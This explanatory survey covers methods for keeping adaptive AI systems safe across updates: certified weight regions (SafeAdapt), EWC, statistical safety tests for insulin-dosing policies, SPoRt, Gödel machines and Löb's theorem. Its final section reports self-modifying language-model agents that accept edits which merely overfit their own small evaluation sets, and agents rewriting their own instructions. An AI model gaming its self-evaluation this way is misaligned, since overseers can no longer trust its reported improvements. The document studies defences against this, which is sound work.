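The largest network in these experiments is the 9,508-neuron digit classifier that Ugare and colleagues used in 2023. The largest that Das and colleagues used in 2026 has 8,448 neurons. Verifiers that start from scratch have handled larger image classifiers, but only for very small changes to a single picture. Elsaleh and colleagues wrote in March 2026 that verification still scales poorly because the underlying problem is NP-complete.

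Leading AI companies do not publish the sizes of their newest language models, but Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, an open model from 2024, has 126 layers with 53,248 neurons in the main processing block of each, or about 6.7 million in total. That is roughly 700 times as many as in the digit classifier. The model uses all of them again for every word or part of a word it processes, so a verifier would have to track ranges through many repetitions. A tool that makes verification two or ten times faster does little to close that gap.

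Safety properties for language models are also less precise than those for ACAS Xu. Engineers can describe a head-on encounter with ranges of distance, angle and speed, but no comparable ranges cover all the ways someone might ask a language model for help with a crime.

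## Game agents confined to a region of parameters proved safe

Wei and Liu saved time by verifying a small range of values for each weight, so the result still applied while the weights stayed inside their ranges. SafeAdapt, which Anisimov and colleagues published in April 2026, makes these ranges as wide as it can before learning resumes, then keeps the weights inside them. The ranges form a certified parameter region, within which no update can break the safety property.

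The researchers tested SafeAdapt on agents that play two simple grid games. In each game, an agent learns one layout and then adapts to another, and the aim is to keep its behaviour on the old layout safe.

### Labelling the unsafe moves

In Frozen Lake, an agent crosses a frozen lake by moving up, down, left or right, one square at a time. It earns one point for reaching the goal, and the game ends if it falls into a hole. A 3 × 3 version, smaller than the ones in the tests, is enough to show the definitions:

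| | Left | Middle | Right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top | A (start) | B | C |
| Middle | D | hole | E |
| Bottom | F | G | H (goal) |

- The unsafety labelling function, U(s, a), equals 1 if action a in state s has any chance of leading directly to an unsafe state, and 0 otherwise. Here U(B, down) = 1 and U(B, left) = 0.
- A safety-critical state is one with at least one unsafe action. These are B, D, E and G.
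- A policy is safe if its top-rated action is a safe one in every safety-critical state.

The other squares need no check because no move from them leads into the hole. A policy that sends the agent in circles forever is also safe, since the definition doesn't require the agent to reach the goal.

The function counts any chance of failure. If the ice were slippery, a move could also carry the agent at right angles to its chosen direction. Moving left or right from B could then end in the hole, and only "up" would be safe.

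Engineers can write this function without a full model of the game. A program can generate the labels from a rule such as "next to a hole, moving towards it is unsafe".

### Listing safe actions, growing the box and clipping

In the first phase, a program lists the safe actions in every safety-critical state. For B, these are up, left and right. The list has to cover every critical state because, after further learning, the agent may visit squares that were not on the old policy's routes.

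In the second phase, the computer builds the certified region around the trained policy. The policy must already be safe, so the researchers first gave it extra training on the listed actions. The region is a box that gives each parameter a range centred on its current value, and the computer searches for the box with the largest volume. For the unit y = wx + b in the first section, with w = 0.7, b = 0.2 and a limit of 1 on y, the largest such box lets each parameter move by 0.05 in either direction.

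The computer enlarges the box in small steps, which requires a measure of safety that changes smoothly. Whether the most probable action is safe has only a yes-or-no answer, so SafeAdapt instead adds up the probabilities that the policy gives to the safe actions. If a state has M safe actions, their total must exceed M/(M + 1). For example, if three of four actions are safe, their total must exceed 75%. At least one safe action then has a probability above 25%, while the unsafe action has less than 25%, so the most probable action is safe.

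A lower threshold would not be sound. Suppose a state has two safe actions with probabilities of 45% and 15%, and an unsafe one with 40%, so the most likely action is safe. If learning changes the probabilities to 38%, 23% and 39%, the safe total rises from 60% to 61%, but the most likely action is now the unsafe one. Both totals are below the threshold of two-thirds, so SafeAdapt would accept neither policy, even though the first is safe.

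The computer alternates between enlarging the box and increasing a penalty that applies when the worst-case total in any critical state falls below the threshold. This process is approximate, so the guarantee depends on a final step in which the computer checks the finished box.

In the third phase, the agent trains on the new task with PPO, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm. After each step, the method clips any parameter outside its range to the nearest endpoint. If a step set w = 0.9 and b = 0.05 for the unit, clipping would change them to 0.75 and 0.15. Like the margin test, clipping blocks this update even though it is safe, but it also stops small steps from adding up to an unsafe change.

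### Interval bounds over weights

Certifying the box requires bounding the behaviour of every network inside it. Interval bound propagation does this by replacing each weight with a range and calculating the lowest and highest value of every neuron, layer by layer.

A small example network has an input of 1, one hidden neuron and two actions. The hidden neuron has a weight of 2, so its value h is 2. The safe action's score is 2h = 4 and the unsafe action's is 1h = 2, so the agent takes the safe action. The table shows what happens when all three weights may vary.

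| Each weight varies by up to | Hidden value | Safe action's score | Unsafe action's score | Proved safe? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 1.8 to 2.2 | 3.24 to 4.84 | 1.44 to 2.64 | yes |
| 0.4 | 1.6 to 2.4 | 2.56 to 5.76 | 0.96 to 3.36 | no |

With changes of up to 0.2, the safe action's lowest possible score is above the unsafe action's highest, so every network in the box takes the safe action. With changes of up to 0.4, the ranges overlap and the proof fails, even though every network in that box is also safe. The safe action's weight is at least 1.6, the unsafe action's is at most 1.4, and both multiply the same h. The proof fails because the bounds use the lowest h for the safe action and the highest h for the unsafe one. Interval bounds can certify changes of up to about 0.28 here, but the network stays safe for any change below 0.5.

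This kind of error grows with depth. Suppose one layer produces two values, a and b, each uncertain by 0.1. The next layer computes a + b and a − b, each uncertain by 0.2. The layer after that adds these results to get 2a, which is uncertain by 0.2. Interval arithmetic gives an uncertainty of 0.4, because it no longer records that b cancels out. If the pattern repeats, the overestimate doubles every two layers and reaches a factor of 32 after ten layers. *BARRIER* (2026), a paper on removing information from trained models, calls this the wrapping effect.

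Interval bounds are still attractive because they need little computation, which Elmecker-Plakolm and colleagues put at no more than four times that of running the network normally. But they warn that uncertainty in the early layers contributes most to the final range, so those layers get very narrow parameter ranges. In a deep enough network, the early layers may be unable to learn at all.

*Probabilistic Safety for Bayesian Neural Networks* (Wicker, Laurenti and colleagues, 2020) compared interval bounds with bounds made of sloping lines, which are tighter because they follow the network's behaviour more closely, but take longer to compute. SafeAdapt could use the tighter bounds, but its experiments used intervals.

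### Frozen Lake and Poisoned Apple

The main Frozen Lake test used a 4 × 4 grid, and the holes were in different places in the new task. Poisoned Apple is played on a 5 × 5 grid, where an agent gains a point for each safe apple and loses one for each poisoned apple. Its new task had the apples in different places. The networks had two hidden layers, with 64 neurons each for Frozen Lake and 256 each for Poisoned Apple.

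Anisimov and colleagues compared SafeAdapt with unrestricted training and with elastic weight consolidation (EWC), which penalises changes to important parameters. The table shows averages over ten runs.

| Game and policy | Old task: critical states handled safely | Old task: episodes without an unsafe action | Old task: reward | New task: reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frozen Lake, before adapting | 100% | 100% | 1.00 | 0.00 |
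| Frozen Lake, unrestricted | 88% | 10% | 0.00 | 1.00 |
| Frozen Lake, EWC | 94% | 60% | 0.30 | 1.00 |
| Frozen Lake, SafeAdapt | 100% | 100% | 0.90 | 1.00 |
| Poisoned Apple, before adapting | 100% | 100% | 1.96 | −0.04 |
| Poisoned Apple, unrestricted | 93% | 100% | 0.91 | 0.96 |
| Poisoned Apple, EWC | 93% | 100% | 1.02 | 0.86 |
| Poisoned Apple, SafeAdapt | 100% | 100% | 0.91 | 0.96 |

In Frozen Lake, SafeAdapt kept agents safe on the old task without reducing their performance on the new one. Unrestricted training made only 12% of the critical states unsafe, but nine of the ten agents trained this way made an unsafe move when they returned to the old lake.

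The benefit was smaller in Poisoned Apple. No agent took a poisoned apple on the old task under any method, so SafeAdapt's advantage was limited to states the agents didn't reach. SafeAdapt's agents also lost as much reward on the old task as agents trained without restrictions, because the certificate protects only safety.

A further test used Frozen Lake layouts of increasing size:

| Grid | Critical states safe, unrestricted | Critical states safe, EWC | Critical states safe, SafeAdapt | SafeAdapt's old-task reward | SafeAdapt's new-task reward |
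|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 × 4 | 53% | 67% | 100% | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 6 × 6 | 52% | 74% | 100% | 0.80 | 1.00 |
| 8 × 8 | 49% | 79% | 100% | 0.88 | 0.88 |

The other two methods scored 1.00 on the new task at every size, so SafeAdapt's restriction slightly lowered its score on the largest grid. The researchers used the same network throughout and suggest that larger grids may need a larger network.

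These games are small enough that full re-verification would also be easy. An 8 × 8 grid has only 64 squares, so running the network once for each critical state would give an exact answer. SafeAdapt's advantage in these games is that it steers learning towards a policy that passes the check. On the main 4 × 4 lake, a check after unrestricted training would have rejected all ten agents, leaving the operator with an old policy that scored nothing on the new task.

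### Why elastic weight consolidation lost safe behaviour

Kirkpatrick, Pascanu and colleagues (2016), in *Overcoming catastrophic forgetting in neural networks*, introduced EWC to help a network keep old skills while it learns new ones. They compare it to attaching each parameter to its old value with a spring. While the network learns the new task, training minimises

L(θ) = L_new(θ) + Σ (λ/2)·F_i·(θ_i − θ_i,old)²

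Here L_new is the error on the new task, λ sets the overall strength of the penalty for changing parameters, and F_i estimates how much parameter i mattered to the old task.

A spring resists movement but has no fixed limit. Suppose a parameter can safely move by 0.3, and the spring's stiffness, λF_i, is 10. If the new task exerts a constant force of 2, the parameter settles 0.2 from its old value, which is safe, but a force of 5 moves it 0.5, past the safe limit. Clipping would stop it at 0.3 however large the force.

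The penalty may also be too weak on some parameters that matter for safety. Anisimov and colleagues estimated F from at most 1,000 states from the old task's training, so a parameter that matters only in a critical state the agent seldom visited could get a weak penalty. The penalty also treats each parameter separately, so it can miss changes that are unsafe only in combination.

EWC was designed to preserve average performance. Kirkpatrick and colleagues trained a network on a series of digit-recognition tasks and reported that its error rate grew only modestly. That is a good result for digit recognition, but if an agent must never enter a hole, even a modest increase in errors is unacceptable.

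The comparison somewhat favours SafeAdapt, which used the list of safe actions to limit its updates, while EWC did not use the list during adaptation. The paper also reports only one strength for EWC's penalty, λ = 5,000. A stronger penalty, or extra training on the listed actions, might have preserved more safe behaviour, though neither would have proved the agent safe. *Who Improves the Robot?* (2026), a survey of robot learning, cites a similar finding that reducing forgetting does not reliably preserve safety. The survey recommends testing robots under both old and current conditions after each update.

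### Limits of the guarantee

SafeAdapt's certificate covers only the old task. The agent may fall into the new lake's holes while it learns, and there is no proof that it will avoid them afterwards. Once the agent has learned to avoid the new hazards, engineers could label them, compute a second box, and keep later learning where the two boxes overlap.

Old and new rules can also conflict. Suppose that in the 3 × 3 example the central hole freezes over and new holes open at C and D. The only route to the goal now starts by moving from A to B and then down, but the old list forbids moving down from B. Without a marker for the current task in each state, the certificate would rule out this route. The Frozen Lake states in the experiments included such a marker, so the network could treat B on the old lake and B on the new lake as different inputs, and the agents could learn a route like this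 one.

The guarantee also holds only if the agent always takes its top-rated action. PPO explores by choosing actions at random according to their probabilities, so the certificate does not cover behaviour during training. With three safe actions, a policy can pass the 75% test and still give the unsafe action a probability of almost 25%.

The proof relies on the labels being correct, so if engineers overlook a hole, SafeAdapt may certify a policy that lets the agent walk into it. The labels also cover only the next step, which is enough in a game where an agent can stop at the edge of a hole. A car that accelerates too close to an obstacle may not crash until several steps later, when no safe action is left. The method assumes that every critical state has at least one safe action, so engineers would have to mark the earlier acceleration as unsafe. Anisimov and colleagues suggest deriving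 such labels from a shield.

The method also needs a finite list of states, so engineers would have to divide continuous measurements such as speed into steps. Wicker and colleagues showed how to compute bounds that cover a range of inputs and a range of weights together, and tested this on aircraft collision avoidance. Extending SafeAdapt this way would add another source of uncertainty to bounds that are already loose.

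Finally, the box may not contain a policy that can do the new task. The theorem does not guarantee one, and the paper leaves the study of box sizes to future work. A larger box is not always more useful. Elmecker-Plakolm and colleagues found that the computer tends to widen the ranges of weights that hardly affect the output, while leaving almost no room to change the weights the next task needs. In a digit-recognition test, a network confined to an ordinary box reached only 20% accuracy on its second task. When the researchers used a small sample of that task to decide which weights to leave free, accuracy rose to 73%. An operator can do this only with some data from the next task in advance.

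### Earlier certified regions and larger networks

In 2020, Wicker and colleagues used boxes of safe weights for a different purpose, to study Bayesian neural networks, whose weights are probability distributions instead of fixed numbers. They found boxes in which every network is safe and added up the boxes' probabilities to get a minimum probability that a randomly drawn network is safe. They applied this method to networks with millions of weights.

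Wołczyk, Piczak and colleagues (2022), in *Continual Learning with Guarantees via Weight Interval Constraints*, used boxes to limit forgetting. Their method, InterContiNet, learns a task and then shrinks the box until every network in it would keep a chosen share of the accuracy. The box for the next task must fit inside the previous one. In one test on pictures of clothing, the network reached 95.3% accuracy on its first task. Guaranteeing 95% of that meant accuracy on that task could not fall below about 90.5%, whatever the network learned later.

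That guarantee applies to the training data, so accuracy on new pictures could fall further. The boxes can also shrink until no learning is possible. On a harder set of photographs, the guarantee covered only 10% of the accuracy achieved. InterContiNet also excludes batch normalisation, a common component of image networks, because it depends on running averages that later data can change.

SafeAdapt builds on a method by Elmecker-Plakolm and colleagues that searches for the largest box instead of accepting any that works. With their method, training a small digit classifier on two tasks took 43 seconds, including 13 seconds to compute the box, compared with 16 seconds for ordinary training and 70 for InterContiNet.

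They also applied the method to larger systems, but certified only the last part of each. For photographs, they used ResNet18, an 18-layer image network, and trained only its final classifier. For text, they took numerical summaries of sentences from language models made by companies such as OpenAI and trained one layer on top to detect hate speech. The certificate guaranteed a minimum accuracy on the original data as that layer learned from new data. The language models never changed, so these tests avoided the problem of loose bounds in deep networks.

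Krukowski, Helm and colleagues (2025), in *InTAct*, tried to avoid the same problem by limiting changes in a layer's output instead of its weights. They record the range of the layer's inputs during earlier tasks and penalise updates that would change its output for inputs in that range. Their theorem bounds the change in each protected layer but not in the whole network, and they too applied it only to a classifier on top of a fixed image model.

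Researchers have obtained only weaker guarantees for whole language models. In *Beyond Average Safety*, Entesari and Fazlyab (2026) adjust each fine-tuning step to limit the share of safety examples on which the model gets much worse. This limit does not cover every prompt a user might write.

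## Insulin dosing rules updated only after a statistical safety test

SafeAdapt needs a list of the safe actions in every critical state. Nobody could write such a list for insulin doses, because the safe dose before a meal depends on the person's body, the meal and the rest of the day. Engineers also cannot verify an exact model of one person's metabolism, but they have records of earlier doses and the blood sugar levels that followed.

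*Preventing undesirable behavior of intelligent machines* (Thomas, Castro da Silva and colleagues, 2019) describes how to update a policy using only such records. In its main medical example, a dosing rule may change only if the data show with high confidence that low blood sugar will not become more common. The general requirement is

Pr(g(a(D)) ≤ 0) ≥ 1 − δ

Here D is the data, a is the learning algorithm, and a(D) is the policy it produces from D. The function g measures how much more harm the new policy causes than the old one, so g ≤ 0 means the new policy is no more harmful. The user chooses δ, the permitted probability of a false acceptance, often 5%. According to the University of Massachusetts Amherst, the researchers call algorithms that meet this requirement Seldonian, after Hari Seldon, a character in Isaac Asimov's fiction.

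The guarantee applies to the procedure rather than to any single policy. If many clinics each ran the algorithm on their own data, at most 5% of them should end up with a more harmful policy. An algorithm that never changed the policy would also meet this guarantee, so researchers have to report how often theirs finds an improvement.

### Splitting the data

The general procedure has four steps:

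1. Divide the records into two parts.
2. Use the first part to search for one candidate policy that looks better than the old one.
3. Use the second part to calculate a lower bound on the candidate's performance.
4. Adopt the candidate if the bound is at least as high as the old policy's performance. Otherwise, keep the old policy.

The split is necessary because a search through many policies will find some that look good by luck. If an operator tests two harmful candidates that each have a 5% chance of passing, the chance that at least one passes can be as high as 10%, and it grows with each additional candidate. Testing a single candidate on records not used in the search keeps the chance at 5%.

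In *High Confidence Policy Improvement*, Thomas, Theocharous and Ghavamzadeh (2015) used a fifth of the records for the search and the rest for the test. Their search also predicts whether a candidate will pass the test, so it avoids policies that look excellent but have little evidence behind them. The 5% limit applies to one update. Over k updates, the total risk can reach k times 5%, as Thomas (2017) noted in a correction to the paper, *Errata for "High Confidence Policy Improvement", ICML 2015*.

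### Importance weighting

Trying the candidate on patients would expose them to it before anyone knew whether it was safe. Thomas, Theocharous and Ghavamzadeh (2015), in *High Confidence Off-Policy Evaluation*, instead estimate its results from data gathered under the old policy. They multiply each recorded result by an importance weight, which shows how much more likely the new policy was to make the same decisions:

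weighted result = R × [π_new(a₁|s₁) / π_old(a₁|s₁)] × … × [π_new(a_T|s_T) / π_old(a_T|s_T)]

R is the result of one complete run, scored from 0 to 1. The run contains T decisions, and π(a|s) is the probability that a policy takes action a in situation s. The average of the weighted results is an unbiased estimate of the new policy's average result.

Suppose the old policy gives a high dose on 20% of days and a low dose on the rest, and the new policy reverses these percentages. High-dose days score 0.9 and low-dose days score 0.7, so the old policy averages 0.74. High-dose days get a weight of 80/20 = 4, and low-dose days get a weight of 20/80 = 0.25. The weighted average is 0.2 × 3.6 + 0.8 × 0.175 = 0.86, which is the average the new policy would get.

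The method works only if the old policy varied its doses. If it never gave a certain dose, the records contain no runs with that dose, and the estimate treats the missing runs as if they had scored zero. This makes the estimate too low, so the lower bound stays valid, but a good candidate may fail the test.

### How much data the test needs

An average from a limited number of runs may be too high by chance. Hoeffding's inequality allows for this. With probability at least 1 − δ,

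true average ≥ observed average − b × √(ln(1/δ) / 2n)

where n is the number of results and b is the largest value a result can take. For 1,000 results between 0 and 1, with an average of 0.80 and δ = 5%, the amount subtracted is about 0.039. The lower bound is then 0.761, which is enough to beat a baseline of 0.75.

Importance weights raise b. The table keeps the same average and baseline. The last row is for a policy that makes three decisions a day, each with a weight of up to 4, so the combined weight can reach 4³ = 64.

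| Largest weight | Amount subtracted, 1,000 results | Lower bound | Results needed to beat 0.75 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (no weighting) | 0.039 | 0.761 | about 600 |
| 10 | 0.387 | 0.413 | about 60,000 |
| 64 | 2.48 | −1.68 | about 2.5 million |

With a largest weight of 10, the bound is far below the baseline, so the test rejects the candidate even though its estimated average is better. With a largest weight of 64, the bound is below zero, the lowest possible score.

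Long runs make this much worse. In the 2015 evaluation paper, Thomas and colleagues tested a simulated car that must rock back and forth to climb a hill, with 20 decisions per run. A weighted result could in theory reach about 2.5 billion, although the largest in 100,000 runs was about 316. The average was 0.191, but Hoeffding's inequality gave a lower bound of about −5.8 million.

They improved the bound by lowering every weighted result above a threshold to that threshold, about 100 in this case. Lowering large values cannot raise the average, so a lower bound on the new average is also a lower bound on the original one. They chose the threshold using a twentieth of the data, kept separate from the rest. The resulting bound was 0.154.

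Even this method can need a lot of data. In a simulation based on a company's website, the new policy for choosing advertisements earned about 0.086 clicks per visitor and the old one about 0.0765. Showing with 95% confidence that the new policy was better took two million visitors. That is practical for a site with hundreds of thousands of visitors a day, but not for one patient. *Off-Policy Interval Estimation with Lipschitz Value Iteration* (2020) found that the method's confidence bound stayed near zero on smaller datasets, and noted that a tight bound could take ten million runs.

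### High-confidence policy improvement

The paper on policy improvement compared the strict bound with two approximate ones, Student's t-test and the bootstrap. The t-test assumes the average follows a bell curve, and the bootstrap estimates uncertainty by repeatedly resampling the data. Both need less data than the strict bound, but their error rates can exceed the chosen limit when their assumptions fail.

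Thomas and colleagues tried all three on a small grid game, the hill-climbing car and website advertising. For the car, no change passed the strict bound with only 50 runs of data, but some did with 900. Improvements could pass the bootstrap with as few as 50. None of the policies that passed in the grid game or advertising were worse than the baseline, and fewer than 0.6% were for the car. The permitted rate was 5%, so the tests were stricter than necessary.

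With little data, the search often chose a candidate that looked excellent on the first part of the records and then failed the test. The researchers reduced this problem by mixing the candidate with the old policy. In an equal mixture, an action that the old policy takes 40% of the time must have a probability between 20% and 70%. For the car, mixing cut the number of runs needed under the strict bound from 900 to 400.

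### The simulated diabetes experiment

People with type 1 diabetes inject insulin before meals to stop their blood sugar from rising too high. Too much insulin can make it dangerously low, which can cause confusion, coma or death. The 2019 experiment used a common formula for the dose:

dose = (blood sugar − target) / CF + carbohydrate in the meal / CR

CF and CR must be set for each individual. Suppose blood sugar is 168 mg/dL, the target is 108 mg/dL, and the meal contains 60 grams of carbohydrate. With CF = 12 and CR = 10, the dose is 5 + 6 = 11 units. Lowering CR to 8.5 raises the dose to about 12.1 units.

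Thomas and colleagues used a simulator that the US Food and Drug Administration accepts in place of animal trials for early tests of insulin treatments. They began with one simulated adult, who ate three meals a day of random size at random times. They assumed a physician had limited CR to between 8.5 and 11 and CF to between 10 and 15. Each day the program drew a random pair of values from these ranges. CR values near 10 worked best, while 8.5 often caused low blood sugar.

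Because its 27 candidates were set in advance, the experiment could test them all on the full records instead of splitting the data. Each candidate covered a quarter of the original range of settings. Each test divided the 5% error limit among 28 bounds, one for each candidate and one for the old policy, so each bound could be wrong with a probability of about 0.18%. A candidate passed if the bounds, which came from t-tests, showed that it caused no more low blood sugar than the old policy. The program then adopted the passing candidate with the best estimated control of both high and low blood sugar.

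This design avoids large importance weights. The program draws settings once a day, so each day has only one ratio. A candidate is four times as likely as the old policy to choose any pair in its own range. The researchers' version of the method divides by four because it ignores days outside that range, so every remaining day has a weight of 1. In effect, the program compares the days that fell in the candidate's range with all days. The researchers also used a rough model of the patient to reduce noise in the estimates. After 180 days, each candidate has about 45 days of evidence.

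For comparison, the researchers ran an algorithm that adopted the candidate with the best estimate and had no safety test. They repeated the experiment 200 times with each algorithm:

- **With the test:** the program sometimes changed the policy after one month of data, and always did after about five months. It never chose a policy that made low blood sugar worse.
- **Without the test:** the program always changed the policy, and with little data it often made low blood sugar worse. By about 75 days, its choices were safe roughly 95% of the time.

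The program with the safety test also began changing the policy frequently at about 75 days, so the test caused little delay. The test helped mainly in the first weeks, when it prevented changes based on too little evidence.

The tested program reduced low blood sugar but often increased the time the patient spent with high blood sugar, because the requirement did not prohibit this. When the researchers changed the requirement to forbid such increases, the program kept the old policy in all 32 trials. This was correct, because every candidate either broke the new requirement or gave worse overall control. In further tests on ten simulated adults, the rate of harmful changes stayed well below 5%.

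The old policy was fairly easy to beat because it drew at random from a range that included dangerous settings. A physician's best fixed setting would be a harder baseline, but the records would then lack the variation required for the test. The requirement also applies to an average, so a policy that passes could still cause a severe episode on an unusual day. Thomas and colleagues present the experiment as a demonstration and call for more realistic simulations before any clinical use, which would also require regulatory approval.

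### Copying the old policy where data are scarce

Another approach lets the new policy differ from the old one only where the records contain enough evidence. *Safe Policy Improvement with Baseline Bootstrapping* (Laroche, Trichelair and Tachet des Combes, 2017) does this by counting how often each action appears in each situation. If the count is below a threshold, the new policy must take that action with the same probability as the old one.

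Suppose the old policy chooses dose A 50% of the time, B 30% and C 20%, and C has fewer records than a set threshold. The new policy keeps C at 20% and gives the other 80% to whichever of A and B looks better. Laroche and colleagues prove that, with high probability, the new policy is at most slightly worse than the old one. A lower threshold allows more change, but the guarantee then permits a larger loss.

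The theoretical thresholds for the number of records are very high. In a grid of 25 squares with four actions, results between −1 and 1, and a discount factor of 0.95, which makes the agent plan roughly 20 steps ahead, guaranteeing with 95% confidence that ordinary training loses no more than 0.1 requires about eight million records of each action in each square. In practice, the operator has to choose a threshold low enough to allow some improvement. Across 100,000 repetitions of the experiments, the method outperformed its competitors both on average and in the worst 1% of runs.

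The guarantee is also better suited to long runs. Laroche and colleagues cite earlier work showing that methods based on importance weighting need exponentially more data as runs get longer, while the possible loss in their own theorem grows only in proportion to the planning horizon. However, the theorem requires a finite number of situations, so it does not cover the neural network with estimated counts that they use for continuous measurements such as blood sugar.

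Two later papers make the method easier to use. *Safe Policy Improvement with Soft Baseline Bootstrapping* (Nadjahi, Laroche and Tachet des Combes, 2019) replaces the fixed threshold with a gradual limit, so the policy can change more where the evidence is stronger. *Safe Policy Improvement with an Estimated Baseline Policy* (Simão, Laroche and Tachet des Combes, 2019) deals with records of human decisions, where the old policy's exact probabilities are unknown. It estimates them from the data and proves that a guarantee still holds. Work with medical records would often require this version.

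### SPoRt and the length of an episode

Cloete, Vertovec and Abate (2025), in *SPoRt*, provide a bound before anyone trains or runs the new policy. They first run the old policy many times to get an upper bound on its probability of failure, ε. They then require that the new policy never makes any action more than α times as likely as the old policy does. Over T steps, any sequence of events can become at most α^T times as likely, so the new policy's probability of failure is at most

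ε × α^T

This limits the importance weights, since each step contributes a ratio of at most α. At every step, the program replaces the learner's proposed action probabilities with the closest ones that satisfy the limit, which takes milliseconds.

In the main test, a simulated robot had to reach a goal within 21 steps without entering a hazard. About 10,000 runs gave an ε of 0.9%. With α = 1.12, the bound on failure is about 10%, and with α = 1.25 it is close to 100%, which guarantees nothing. Longer episodes allow less change. To keep the bound at 10%, α could be at most about 1.024 for 100 steps and 1.0024 for 1,000.

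The robot was much safer than the bound suggested. In 1,000 test runs at each setting, the upper bound on its failure rate stayed at about 2.5%, even at α = 1.25. That figure is higher than 0.9% mainly because it comes from fewer runs. But the guaranteed improvement was small. At α = 1.12, the robot reached the goal only 2.1% sooner than under the old policy.

At α = 100, a policy trained under the limit reached the goal 14% sooner, and tests still bounded its failure rate at about 2.5%. At the same setting, a policy trained without regard to safety and limited only afterwards typically steered through the hazard. SPoRt's advance bound could not distinguish the two policies, so an operator who wanted the larger improvement would have to rely on tests of the new policy.

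In 2026 Anisimov and colleagues made the same criticism of the bound for long episodes. They added that SPoRt adapts a policy to one task and does not address whether the policy stays safe on earlier tasks. But unlike SafeAdapt, SPoRt needs only a way to recognise a failed run.

### When future patients differ from past ones

All these methods assume that future conditions will resemble those in the recorded data. Thomas and colleagues warn in the policy improvement paper that their guarantees are only approximate if the environment changes.

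Suppose a new dosing policy scores 0.80 on patients like those in the records, and the old one scores 0.75 on everyone. The new policy passes the test, but it scores only 0.55 on a type of patient who doesn't appear in the records. If 30% of future patients are of this type, the new policy's average falls to 0.725, below that of the old one. Collecting more records from the original population would make the operator more confident in the 0.80 figure without revealing the problem.

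The diabetes experiment tests each person separately, which avoids errors from mixing patients, but it assumes that the person's future days resemble past ones. The simulation varied meals but left out exercise, which can change blood sugar considerably. Someone who takes up running might need less insulin, and a policy that passed the test on inactive days could then cause low blood sugar.

Companies often retrain advertising policies every day to keep up with changes. Retraining that often is harder for a single patient, because the insulin test needs one to five months of data. If the patient's body or habits change faster than that, the older records are out of date, and there are too few recent ones for a new policy to pass the test. The operator can keep checking a policy after an update. In the advertising simulation, Thomas and colleagues collected data from a million more visitors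 under the new policy, and the recalculated bound supported keeping it.

SPoRt's theorem allows for some change in the environment. If the policy stays the same but each possible outcome of a step becomes at most 5% more likely, the bound on failure over 21 steps grows by a factor of 1.05²¹, or about 2.8. In the robot test, the bound would rise from 0.9% to about 2.5%. But applying the theorem requires knowing in advance how large the change can be, and it does not cover outcomes that were previously impossible, such as a reaction to a drug the patient had never taken.

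## Agents that modify themselves again and again

The insulin program allows up to a 5% chance of a harmful change at each update. An agent that keeps modifying itself may face thousands of such decisions, and each change can affect how it proposes the next one. To keep the total risk bounded, either every decision must be free of error, or the chance of error must shrink quickly enough from one decision to the next that the chances add up to a small total.

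### The Gödel machine

In 2003, the computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber proposed an error-free design called the Gödel machine, which can rewrite any part of its own program, including the part that searches for proofs. It starts with a formal description of its hardware, surroundings and goal. It makes a rewrite only after finding a proof that doing so would serve the goal better than carrying on as before, with the option of finding a better rewrite later.

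If the description is accurate and the proof system is sound, a million rewrites are no more likely to include a bad decision than a single rewrite is. But the description may include probabilities, so a good decision can still turn out badly by chance.

According to *Statistical Gödel Machines* (Wu, Yin and colleagues, 2025), the practical difficulty is obtaining the description and the proof for a complex learning system. An engineer may expect a lower learning rate to make an image classifier more accurate, but has no axioms from which to prove it.

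### Trusting a successor that uses the same proofs

Martin Löb's 1955 theorem also implies a difficulty in principle for proof-based self-modification. Suppose an agent acts only when a proof system, T, proves that the action is safe, and it considers building a successor that follows the same rule.

1. The successor will take an action b only if T proves "b is safe".
2. Before building the successor, the agent has to prove that all of the successor's actions will be safe.
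3. For each action, it therefore needs the statement "if T proves that b is safe, then b is safe".
4. By Löb's theorem, T can prove that statement only if it can also prove "b is safe" directly.

The agent can therefore approve the successor only for actions that the agent itself could already prove safe. This defeats the purpose of a successor meant to handle situations that the agent cannot work through in advance. A Gödel machine has the same problem when the value of a rewrite depends on later rewrites, which its successor will also accept on the basis of proofs.

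The agent could trust a successor with a weaker proof system, since a stronger system can often prove a weaker one sound. But each generation would then have to be weaker than the last. Some narrow rewrites avoid this problem. For example, an agent can replace a routine with a faster one if it proves that both always give the same answer.

### How errors add up

A statistical test needs no such proof, but it can be wrong. If an agent tests 100 unsafe updates independently, each with a 5% false acceptance rate, the chance that at least one passes is 1 − 0.95¹⁰⁰, or 99.4%, and on average five do. If only ten of the 100 updates are unsafe, the chance that at least one unsafe one passes is still 40%.

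Many self-modifying agents use a weaker rule than this, keeping a change if it raises their score on a small set of questions. *PACE* (ZayxShawn, 2026) points out that an agent may apply this rule hundreds of times to the same questions, so it collects changes that happened to suit them. In one experiment, small language models edited their own instructions for solving school maths problems, using 40 questions to judge each edit. No large improvement was available, yet the agents accepted 13 to 21 edits per run. On a separate set of 120 questions, 72% to 100% of the accepted edits brought no improvement, and the weakest agent lost 4.9 percentage points of accuracy.

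ZayxShawn's alternative treats the test as a series of bets. The old and new versions answer the same questions, and questions that both get right or both get wrong don't count. The stake starts at 1, grows by half each time only the new version is right, and falls by half each time only the old version is right. The agent accepts the edit when the stake reaches 20, which takes eight wins with no losses, or ten wins with one loss.

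If the new version is no better, the bets are fair at best. A player who starts a fair game with 1 has at most a 1 in 20 chance of ever reaching 20, so the false acceptance rate is at most 5%. This remains true even if the agent checks the stake after every question and stops at any point. Tests with this property are called "anytime-valid".

In a second experiment, ZayxShawn gave the agents a harmful instruction that they could remove. Under the usual rule, a model with 3 billion parameters accepted an average of three edits per run, and 30% of them brought no improvement. With the betting test, it accepted only the removal of the harmful instruction. Its average gain was 74 points with the betting test and 54 under the usual rule. That difference could be due to chance, because each method had only five runs, but the results varied much less with the betting test.

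### An error budget that shrinks with each test

ZayxShawn's test limits the chance of a false acceptance to 5% for each edit, not for the whole run. To keep the chance of any false acceptance over the whole run to at most 5%, an operator can set the limit for the kth test to 5%/[k(k + 1)]. These limits never add up to more than 5%, because 1/[k(k + 1)] equals 1/k − 1/(k + 1) and most terms cancel in the sum. The chance of at least one false acceptance is at most the sum of the separate chances, even if the tests are not independent.

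A smaller share requires stronger evidence. The table applies these shares to ZayxShawn's bets, where the stake must reach 1 divided by the permitted error.

| Test | Permitted error | Budget used so far | Wins in a row needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1st | 2.5% | 2.5% | 10 |
| 2nd | 0.83% | 3.3% | 12 |
| 10th | 0.045% | 4.5% | 19 |
| 100th | 0.0005% | 4.95% | 31 |
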